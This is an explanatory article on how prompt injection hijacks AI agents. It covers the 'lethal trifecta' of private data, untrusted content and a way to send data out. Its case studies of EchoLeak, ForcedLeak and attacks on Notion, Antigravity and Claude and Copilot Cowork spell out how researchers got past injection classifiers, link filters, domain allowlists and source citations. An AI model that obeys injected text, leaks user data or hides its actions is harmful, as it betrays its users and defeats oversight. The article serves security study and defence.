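# Agent capability combinations that turn prompt injection into serious harm

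## Agents, tools and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and choose its next step from what they return. A tool is any function that a surrounding program offers to the model, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes instructions into content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they had come from its user. The attacker needs no password and no access to the user's computer. A hijacked agent, one that is following injected instructions, keeps all the permissions its user gave it, so the damage depends largely on what those permissions cover.

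The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the model and its tools follow a path that a programmer has fixed in code, while in an agent the model directs that path as it goes. An injected sentence can therefore make an agent take a step that the programmer left out. It cannot do this in a fixed workflow, though it can still spoil the text that the workflow produces.

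### The agent loop

Picture an email assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. One morning its user asks it to summarise what arrived overnight and to answer a colleague's question about Thursday's meeting. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex goes through, and the email assistant would go through much the same one:

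1. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The harness submits the prompt. Software turns the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for fragments of text, and the model generates further tokens that continue the sequence.
3. The output is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and its inputs. Here the first output is a request to fetch the unread mail.
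4. The harness runs the tool. The model itself executes nothing.
5. The harness appends the result, in this case the full text of the overnight emails, to the prompt and submits the longer prompt to the model.

The cycle repeats from the second step. The next output might be a request to search for the earlier thread about Thursday, and the one after that might be a request to send a reply. The last output might be a plain summary, which ends the run because it contains no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

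Agents are useful because the results of their tool calls go back into the prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The user dictated none of these steps, and the output of each one shaped the next. An agent that ignored what its tools returned would be useless, so ignoring everything it reads is not a workable defence against prompt injection.

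The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one pass. The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation, and every tool's inputs and outputs all take up space in this window. When it is nearly full, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

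A session is one run of an agent with one context window, and it ends when someone clears that context. The context does not reset between requests, so a malicious email that the assistant reads at nine o'clock can still be there at noon, when the user asks for something unrelated. Leaving the session and resuming it later may not remove the email either, because in Anthropic's system resuming a session restores the full context, including the files that the agent had read.

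### Tools, connectors and permissions

A connector packages the tools for an outside service so that a user can attach a mailbox or calendar to an agent without writing code. Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user interacts with; it holds the conversation and enforces user consent. A server provides tools for a service such as a mailbox. The host creates one client for each server, and the client carries messages between them.

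Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a typical example, a weather tool that takes a city name or zip code. The client finds it by asking the server for its list of tools. When the model's output requests the tool for New York, the client sends the call and gets back a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions. A mail server would offer its search tool in the same way, but the text it returned would be written by a stranger.

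MCP is designed so that no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host combines the servers' outputs in the model's context window, where they are no longer isolated from each other. Text from a web-search server can therefore lead the model to request a call to the mail server, without either server breaking any rule.

(MCP once had sessions of its own, in the narrower sense of a lasting link between a client and a server. The revision of July 2026 removed them, as the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) confirms. That makes servers easier to run in large numbers. It leaves the agent's context as it was.)

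Permissions limit what an agent can do at two points, the credential and the harness. The credential carries the rights a user grants when connecting an account. A mailbox connector, for example, might be allowed to read mail but not send it, and an MCP server may then list only the tools those rights allow. The harness sits between the model's requests and the tools. In Anthropic's system, the person who sets up the agent can approve some tools in advance, block others, and require a human decision for the rest or hand that decision to a second model that classifies requests. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach.

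The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Ordinary permission rules are also limited because they can check which tool the model has requested and with what inputs, but not why. A rule that lets the assistant send email without asking applies whether the idea came from the user or from a message in the inbox. In a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel said that lists of pre-approved commands made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the hijacked agent needed.

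### How text becomes a tool call

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a website's form field and the database runs it. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a chatbot into producing something embarrassing. The Frontier Model Forum uses "prompt injection" more broadly and counts malicious text that the user types as "direct" injection. With agents, the worrying kind is indirect injection, in which a third party writes the text and the victim is the user whose permissions the agent holds.

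*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the simplest form of prompt injection. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Part of the document the model was supposed to assess has become an instruction to the model.

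The same confusion has wider effects when the model has tools. For example, a user asks for a summary of their inbox or a web page. The harness fetches the text and appends it to the prompt, as it should. The text contains a passage phrased as a task for the assistant, possibly in white on a white background so that a human reader would miss it. The model generates a continuation of everything in its context, and this continuation may be a request for a tool call that carries out the attacker's task. The request is well formed and nothing in it shows that it came from the attacker, so the harness checks it against the permission rules and runs the tool.

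Models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Prompts carry labels that indicate which text the model should weigh more heavily. In OpenAI's system, for example, a developer's message outranks a user's. But these labels do not stop the model from acting on the rest of the text. Current models resist many but not all injection attempts.

Databases can prevent injection by letting a programmer send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never executes the input, whatever it contains. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent protection, since a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no inherent category of "instruction". This argument is based on how present models work and doesn't rule out every possible design, but nobody has yet produced a design with such a protection.

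### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security called part of this problem the "confused deputy". In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could ask the compiler to write debugging output to any file they named, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file chose that. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, found that it was, and let it overwrite the bills.

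The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. He considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some requests to write there might be legitimate. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep updating the list. He prefers to use capabilities, which are keys that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer would have to give the compiler a key to the output file, so they could not choose the billing file, for which they had no key.

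An agent with access to a mailbox is in the compiler's position, because it can use the user's authority to carry out a request in a stranger's email. Its position is arguably worse, because Tymshare's customer could choose only the file name, while the author of an injected email can try to choose the whole action, including the tool, messages and recipient. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that a programmer can repair a compiler but some confusion will remain in a language model, and that the designer should ask what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

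### One email, three assistants

The answer to that question varies considerably between versions of the email assistant. Suppose the user is negotiating a contract, and an attacker who knows this sends an email that looks like a routine note from a supplier. The email contains a hidden request for the assistant to find the user's messages about the negotiation, include their contents in its summary and send a copy to the attacker's address. Suppose also that the model tries to comply. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar attack as an example.

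The first version of the assistant can only fetch new mail and show a summary as plain text. It has no tool for searching old mail or sending mail, so even if the model requests either action, the harness has nothing to run. The injected text can still distort the summary, and the user may act on it. The summary might omit a message the user needed to see, or repeat the attacker's claims as though the assistant had verified them.

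The second version can also search old mail. Now the model's request for the negotiation messages succeeds, their text enters the context, and the summary of the morning's mail includes the user's lowest acceptable price. The attacker has still learned nothing, because the summary appears only on the user's screen. But the user might paste it into a message to colleagues without reading it closely. And if the display loads images from web addresses in the text, an address can include the price, which is then sent to whoever runs the image server.

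The third version can also send email. The assistant fetches the new mail, searches for the negotiation, sends what it found to the attacker's address and then shows the user a summary, which may be accurate. The user had authorised the assistant to make every tool call involved in this theft. The model made the same mistake in all three versions, treating the supplier's note as a request, but only the third version combined private data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

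## The lethal trifecta and the argument for it

Willison set out the definition on 16 June 2025. The lethal trifecta is a combination of three capabilities in one system:

- access to private data, which he notes is a very common reason for giving a model tools at all;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off.

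If an agent has all three, he wrote, an attacker can "easily trick" it into fetching private data and sending it to them.

The definition came from bug reports. Willison's post lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in February 2025. The cases in between include products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. In the weeks before he wrote the post, researchers reported three more, in GitLab's Duo chatbot, GitHub's official MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

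Many early attacks needed no tool to send data. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes a common one: the chat window loaded an image from an address that contained the user's data, the same route that was open to the second email assistant. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The models could still be fooled afterwards, but the stolen data could no longer reach the attacker.

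Willison coined the name shortly before he published the definition. On 23 May 2025, he described the three conditions together in a post about GitLab but didn't name them. Three days later, he called them the lethal trifecta in a post about GitHub's server. He had worried that users would create the combination by using several connectors together, but GitHub's server supplied all three conditions in a single connector.

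### The argument, premise by premise

Willison does not number his premises, but his argument has four:

1. An attacker who can place text in front of the model may be able to control it.
2. A hijacked agent can do whatever its tools allow.
3. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs something worth reading, a way to give the instruction and a way to get the result out.
4. No filter stops every injection.

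He concludes that the reliable way to prevent the theft is to remove one of the three ingredients.

The first premise uses the word "may" because it requires only that control is possible. In June 2025 Willison saw "a very good chance" that a model would obey an instruction planted on a web page, which is too strong for the best current models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist similar ones, and the competitors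 may have been more skilled than a typical attacker. Still, the results show that control is possible.

The second premise is Hardy's confused deputy again. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security vendor Ox Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." As a prediction, the premise is too strong, because the harness may refuse a call or ask the user first. It is also too narrow, because a chat window that loads images automatically will contact an outside server even if the agent has no tool for doing so. The premise should therefore cover the agent's tools and anything the surrounding software does with its output.

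Premise three is closer to a definition than to a finding. Stealing data by injection requires secret data that the agent can read, hostile text that reaches the model, and a way to send the data out. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which describes a system for checking the code that agents write before it runs, divides the problem in a similar way. In that paper, a harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not supposed to have. The trifecta covers only the first of these harms, and only when an injection causes it. A user who picks the wrong recipient, or a dishonest connector, can leak the same mailbox without any hostile text in the agent's context. The three ingredients need not all be present at the same moment, because an agent's saved notes can carry an instruction into a later session.

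The fourth premise is an observation about present technology, so it could stop being true. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence in question, got past published defences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". The best evidence to the contrary is Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that none of 720 attempts had succeeded against three of its models in a test it had commissioned. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. No successes in 720 independent attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and the test is weak evidence about kinds of attack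 it did not include.

Willison takes his standard from web security, where he considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

The conclusion follows from the third premise alone. If theft requires three ingredients, removing any one of them prevents it, regardless of how easily the model is tricked or how well the filter works. The first two premises explain why it is dangerous to leave all three ingredients in place, and the fourth explains why anyone would give up a useful capability instead of using a better filter. Willison's advice would still be correct if a perfect filter existed, but nobody would need to follow it.

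In practice, the protection depends on whether the removed ingredient is really gone. Willison said in his talk that removing any one of the three is enough to prevent the attack. The Economist was more cautious in a September 2025 article, which Mint reprinted. It said that removing one "greatly" reduces the possibility of harm, but that avoiding the trifecta does not guarantee that a system has no vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible because Willison was describing one kind of data theft and an ingredient that is truly absent, while the article covers security in general, including systems whose owners may have overlooked a way for data to leave.

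So an attacker needs all three ingredients to steal data by injection, but their presence only makes the theft possible. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) gives an example involving skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular job. The attacker in this experiment knew which skills the agent had, posed as a business partner and emailed a request for audit-related correspondence, naming the skill that could send it. The user had told the agent, in general terms, to handle whatever the inbox required. The agent took this instruction as permission and sent the data to the attacker, although none of its skills was malicious. In another condition, the agent refused, even though the user's request and the email were the same and all three ingredients were again present.

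### Eight versions of the email assistant

An assistant can have or lack each of the three capabilities, which gives eight combinations. The table covers the case where the model obeys any instruction it reads, so only the capabilities limit the damage.

| Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | What the assistant does | What an attacker gains by injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Corrects the grammar of a public notice that the user types in | Nothing |
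| Yes | No | No | Searches the user's own notes and shows the results as plain text | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No | Summarises a public newsletter | A false or slanted summary |
| No | No | Yes | Emails a public notice to a list that the user has published | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Reads and searches the inbox and shows the results as plain text | A false summary, which private details can make more convincing; no data leaves |
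| Yes | No | Yes | Searches the user's own notes and emails the results | Nothing, though the assistant may still pick the wrong recipient by mistake |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reads a public newsletter and sends email | Messages sent in the user's name, such as scams; no private data |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads and searches the inbox and sends email | The contents of the mailbox |

An attacker gains nothing from the four assistants that read only what their user wrote, because the attacker has no way to get text to the model. An attacker can gain something from each of the other four, but can steal private data from only one. The newsletter assistant that can send email shows that an agent can do harm without the full trifecta. Willison says in his talk that the trifecta is about stealing data, and that exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to cause harm when an agent's tools can do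 other damage.

Several of the "no" entries are hard to achieve in a real product. Earlier messages in a chat may be private, so the newsletter assistant has no private data only if its user has shared nothing personal in that session. The user's own notes are no longer trusted content once the user pastes a stranger's email into them.

An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, as the article in Mint points out, so any assistant that reads one already has two of the trifecta's three parts. Only two of the table's eight versions therefore apply to it, one that can send data out and one that can't. Willison usually advises removing the ability to send data out, since he thinks this reduces usefulness the least.

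### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of the full combination in a major product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and made it public that June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

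Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot searched that email along with everything else.

Microsoft had a classifier, a second model meant to detect injected instructions and keep them away from Copilot. The researchers got past it by writing as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. To make sure Copilot would find the message, they sent one long email divided into parts, each disguised as a guide to a routine subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence. An employee who asked Copilot about one of these subjects would bring the email into the model's context.

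The press called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on a link. However, SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began only when the user asked Copilot about something the email mentioned. That condition is easy to meet in an office where people ask Copilot questions all day, but the attacker could not choose when it would happen.

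Once the injected text was in the context, the attack could reach anything else there. Ravia lists the chat history, documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The email included an instruction to pick out the most sensitive item, so the attacker didn't need to know what secrets existed.

Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025), so the researchers had it write a web address that contained the secret. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser loads automatically.

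The last barrier was that Microsoft allowed the Copilot page to load images only from approved domains. The researchers first found a way around this through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They then found a Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch any outside address on request. The browser contacted this service, which passed the secret on to the attacker. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the user would have had little chance of tracing the leak.

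The attack therefore got past four safeguards: the classifier, the link filter, the list of approved domains and the source citations. Each worked against the obvious version of the attack but failed against a variant, as we would expect from Willison's fourth premise. Any one of three design changes would have stopped the attack, whatever the email said. Copilot could have ignored mail from outside the organisation, kept internal documents out of any context that included such mail, or shown its answers without loading anything from the web. The first two changes would have made Copilot much less useful.

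The repair took about five months. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, as saying this was on the "(very) high side". He said Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

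Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. According to the official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an unauthorised attacker could "disclose information over a network". Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The only known attackers to use EchoLeak were the researchers, so "real-world" in Reddy and Gujral's subtitle is true of the product but not of any known attack on customers. Microsoft's spokesperson thanked the researchers for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Three days after the advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, although Copilot's default configuration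 had left most organisations at risk until recently. Nothing public contradicts these statements, but outsiders have little to check them against, because the service ran on Microsoft's machines and the attack was built to leave the user no trace.

### Disputes over the name

Willison chose the phrase "lethal trifecta" because it doesn't reveal what the three parts are, and he hoped people would therefore look up the definition. Many people who heard his previous term, "prompt injection", had guessed its meaning incorrectly and never looked it up.

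One complaint is that "lethal" is far too strong, because a leaked mailbox kills nobody and others in the field are discussing threats to human life. Security specialists use the word more loosely, for something that defeats a system's protection. The record so far supports a milder word. EchoLeak has no known victims, and Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. But in his standard example, an assistant forwards password reset emails, and whoever receives them can take over the user's other accounts. The word is more misleading about certainty than about severity, since an agent with all three capabilities may never leak anything.

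A more serious complaint is that people no longer agree on what the three parts are. The analyst John Burke writes in TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* that security has no universal definition of the trifecta and that different experts pick different trios. Some include the power to change other systems, the pursuit of long-term goals without human confirmation, or the speed at which agents act. *ASTELD* (2026) credits the phrase to Microsoft's analysis of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and widens the third part to include acting on external services. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists access to credentials, reading files and sending data over a network, because it checks what skills are able to do and treats untrusted content as the way an attack arrives. Envisioning's glossary entry *Lethal Trifecta* wrongly credits Willison with a trio that includes persistent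 memory and wrongly dates it to 2024.

Although usage of the term has drifted, some writers still use it for Willison's original three capabilities. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the three and credits him, and Burke says that discussions often centre on them.

The choice of trio matters because the advice to remove any one part works only if each part is necessary for the harm. Each of Willison's three parts is necessary for data theft. Access to credentials, part of the trio in *When Safe Skills Collide*, isn't necessary, because an agent without it can still send out ordinary files, a pattern the paper lists separately as data exfiltration. Memory of earlier sessions, part of the glossary's version, isn't necessary either, because EchoLeak worked within a single exchange and Copilot would have leaked data without it.

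## What counts as private data, untrusted content and a way out

A designer who wants to remove one of Willison's three parts must first recognise it. Working demonstrations have used a sales enquiry as an attack and a web search to send out data, though few people would think of either that way. Between September 2025 and July 2026, researchers published ways to get private data out of six agents: Salesforce's Agentforce, Notion 3.0, Google's Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and the web fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, so they may overestimate the possible damage, but they describe the attacks in enough detail to show which barrier failed.

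### Private data

Private data is anything the agent can read that the attacker cannot and should not, so whether something is private depends on who the attacker is. A client list that every employee can open is private if the attacker is an outsider, but not if the attacker is an employee.

An assistant can hold private data before its user connects anything to it. Claude remembers facts from past conversations, and Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, counts those memories as private data. In *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger shows how an attacker could steal a user's most recent conversation through a document the user had asked Claude to summarise.

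The user's own prompt also counts as private data. If someone pastes in a medical letter and asks what it means, the letter is in the same context as any web page the agent reads next. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that could take private conversations from a Claude session with no connectors.

Private data also includes what the agent can work out. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw in Claude's web fetch tool, had never told Claude his home city. Claude inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon, according to *The Read-Only Lie* by the pseudonymous blogger dyb. A user who deletes an address from the agent's stored memories may leave enough behind for the agent to reconstruct it.

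Credentials are easy to overlook as private data because they may reveal nothing themselves, but they give access to other data and services. The Antigravity attack targeted a file of keys to the user's Amazon cloud account. The Copilot Cowork attack targeted download links that work for anyone who has them, so an attacker who obtained a link could download the whole file. For coding agents, Willison recommends using only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. The agent can still leak these credentials, but a thief can do much less with them.

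### Untrusted content

Whether content is untrusted depends on who could have written or altered it, not on where it is stored. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, for example, can put a stranger's text among a company's own records. When a visitor fills in a form on the company's website, the entry goes into the customer database as a sales enquiry, or "lead", and an employee may later ask Agentforce about it. The security company Noma, which named its attack ForcedLeak, checked how much text each field of the form would accept. Its report, reproduced in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), gives limits of 40 or 80 characters for names and email addresses, which is too few for a useful injection, and 42,000 for the description field.

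Support systems raise the same problem. The help-desk service Zendesk can turn an incoming email into a ticket in Jira, which programmers use to track their work, and a coding agent may then read that ticket. When the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack by this route in August 2025, the makers of the coding agent Cursor advised users to use only connectors with trusted content. Willison called following this advice "pretty difficult", because an attacker has so many ways to get text in front of the model.

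Shared documents are untrusted unless the user knows who has edited them. In the Notion attack, the hostile text was in a PDF that looked like a report on customer feedback. In the attacks on Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork, it was in a skill that the user had found online. Copilot Cowork loads every skill from a particular folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, so saving one downloaded skill there can put a stranger's text among the agent's instructions. The injection took up five lines of an 81-line file.

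Pages on trusted sites are also untrusted content if strangers can edit them. A familiar web address shows who runs the server, but the posts on Reddit and the issues that GitHub's connector fetches can come from anyone with an account. Images can be untrusted content too. The security team at the browser company Brave hid instructions in an image, using text too faint for a person to see, and the AI browser Comet followed them when given a screenshot.

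A user can't reliably check a page for hostile text by opening it, because a server can send agents a different version. Paul's fake coffee shop site showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

Even the user's message may contain text the user didn't write. The attack that Oasis Security found began with a link that opened Claude with a partly invisible prompt already filled in. Willison (2025) points out in *Claude API* that many applications also add outside text to the user's message before the model receives it. Trusting everything labelled as coming from the user would then mean trusting the attacker's text too.

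### A way out

An outbound channel is any agent action whose effect an outsider can observe, whatever the tool's purpose. For example, to read a web page, an agent must send a request to its server, and the server's owner can record the address requested. A tool that fetches web pages can therefore send data out in the address, even though people often call it "read-only" because it doesn't change the page.

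The attacker doesn't have to run a server either. The security firm General Analysis described an attack on a coding agent connected to Supabase, a database service. The agent copied secret access tokens from one table into a reply on a support ticket that the attacker had opened and could read. Willison notes that Supabase's recommended read-only setting removes this channel, since the attack depended on writing to the database.

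Computer scientists have studied the general problem since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson wrote about what he called covert channels, which carry information although nobody designed them to. dyb lists several that an agent might offer, including the timing, order and number of its requests. Even an agent that can visit only one address can leak information this way, because the owner of that address can see whether and when it visited. Few attackers would bother with so little information, and the six attacks used channels that could carry much more.

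### Permitted addresses that an attacker could read

Three of the six products limited the agent or its display to an approved list of addresses, but in each case the researchers found an entry on the list that would pass data to them.

Agentforce displayed its answers in a web page whose Content Security Policy, like Microsoft's in EchoLeak, let the browser load images only from approved domains. But one of Salesforce's approved domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. When an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead and answer its questions, the agent put other leads' email addresses into an image URL on that domain, and loading the image sent them to Noma's server.

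Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and added a second barrier, on the agent's output. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a list of trusted addresses would ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated" through prompt injection. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* (2025) reports that enforcement began on 8 September and that customers' administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that in August the company had also begun requiring human confirmation before agents took certain actions, such as adding a comment to a support case. Confirmation is a sensible precaution against other attacks, but it doesn't address ForcedLeak, which needed only an image in an answer.

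The list in Google's code editor Antigravity had a more obvious hole. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a user who asks the agent to follow a programming guide found online. Text in the guide, in a font one point high, tells the agent to collect code and credentials and open a web address containing them. Two default settings should have prevented this:

- The agent's file-reading tool refused to open the file that held the credentials. The agent got round this by printing the file with a terminal command, which the restriction did not cover.
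- The agent's browser could open only approved domains. One of them was webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Programmers use it for testing, and the attacker used it to collect the keys.

The attack also required the user to have switched on the browser tools, but PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, found three other ways to get data out without them. PromptArmor published the flaw without first reporting it privately because Google already listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working on. It is less clear whether Google has fixed this particular gap. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, a secondary source, reports that webhook.site was still on the default list in March 2026. Removing it would not have stopped every leak, since *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026)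 described another one from Antigravity that used images displayed in the chat.

Anthropic's list of allowed destinations for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, included one that looked safer than either of these because Anthropic runs it. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only a few outside addresses. One of them was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude and store files. The API stores an uploaded file in whichever account matches the key sent with it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an injection that supplied the attacker's key. Cowork uploaded a loan document containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account, and no step required the user's approval.

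Rehberger had reported the same gap in Claude's chat product on 25 October 2025. He found that the service accepted up to 30 megabytes per upload. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. He proposed making the virtual machine communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would block the attacker's key while leaving the address on the list.

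It is unclear how completely Anthropic has closed the gap. dyb's table of Claude flaws records that Anthropic restricted access to the file service after Rehberger's report, but PromptArmor used the service in an attack in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, and described the flaw as unresolved. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files. The Oasis Security attack also used the file service. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* says that, when it was published, Anthropic had fixed the injection through the link but was still working on the remaining problems.

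### Tools that did not look like ways to send data

In the other three products, the data left through an ordinary feature that seemed to send nothing to outsiders.

Notion, a service for shared notes and documents, gave its agents a web search tool in version 3.0. Abi Raghuram of the security firm CodeIntegrity showed that the tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms. Instructions hidden in a PDF, in white text on a white background, told the agent to read a client list and join the names, companies and revenue figures into one line. It was then to "search" for an address on the attacker's server that ended with that line, and the server recorded the request with the client data in it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) discussed the case in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* as an example of the lethal trifecta, and remarked that its three capabilities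 are "basically the point of AI agents".

The existing barrier was the workspace's access controls, which determine who can read which pages. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* reports CodeIntegrity's view that such controls are not enough. They worked as intended in this attack, since the user was allowed to read the client list and so was the agent acting for that user. But nothing limited where the agent could send the list. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, suggested that Notion could stop the search tool from accepting web addresses. Notion's help pages describe better detection of hidden commands in uploaded files, and settings that let administrators turn off web search or restrict the addresses agents can use. The detector might miss a well-disguised command. Turning off web search closes this route completely, but only for customers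 who change the setting.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, reports that the agent can message its own user without approval, and that the user can't change this setting. These messages can leak data because Outlook and Teams can load images from outside servers when the user opens a message. In the reported attack, the hijacked agent sent its user a Teams message containing images whose addresses included download links for the user's files. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and the attacker received the links.

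PromptArmor demonstrated the attack in Teams and says email offers the same route. The attack succeeded in all five trials, a small number but enough to rule out a fluke. Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models Copilot Cowork was using, searched more widely than the default setting and leaked more documents. A user who checked the agent's action log could see that it had posted a message, but not what the message contained.

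PromptArmor doesn't mention a fix from Microsoft. It suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files, which makes the stolen links useless. But this severely restricts users, who can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Microsoft's desktop applications. A less disruptive remedy might be to stop Outlook and Teams from loading outside images in messages that an agent has written.

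### Spelling out a name with links

The July 2026 attack on Claude's web fetch tool is the most instructive of the six because the barrier was unusually well designed. Anthropic let Claude open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those the user had typed or the search tool had returned, so Claude could not add private data to the end of an address and open it. The harness enforced this rule, so injected text could not bypass it by persuading the model.

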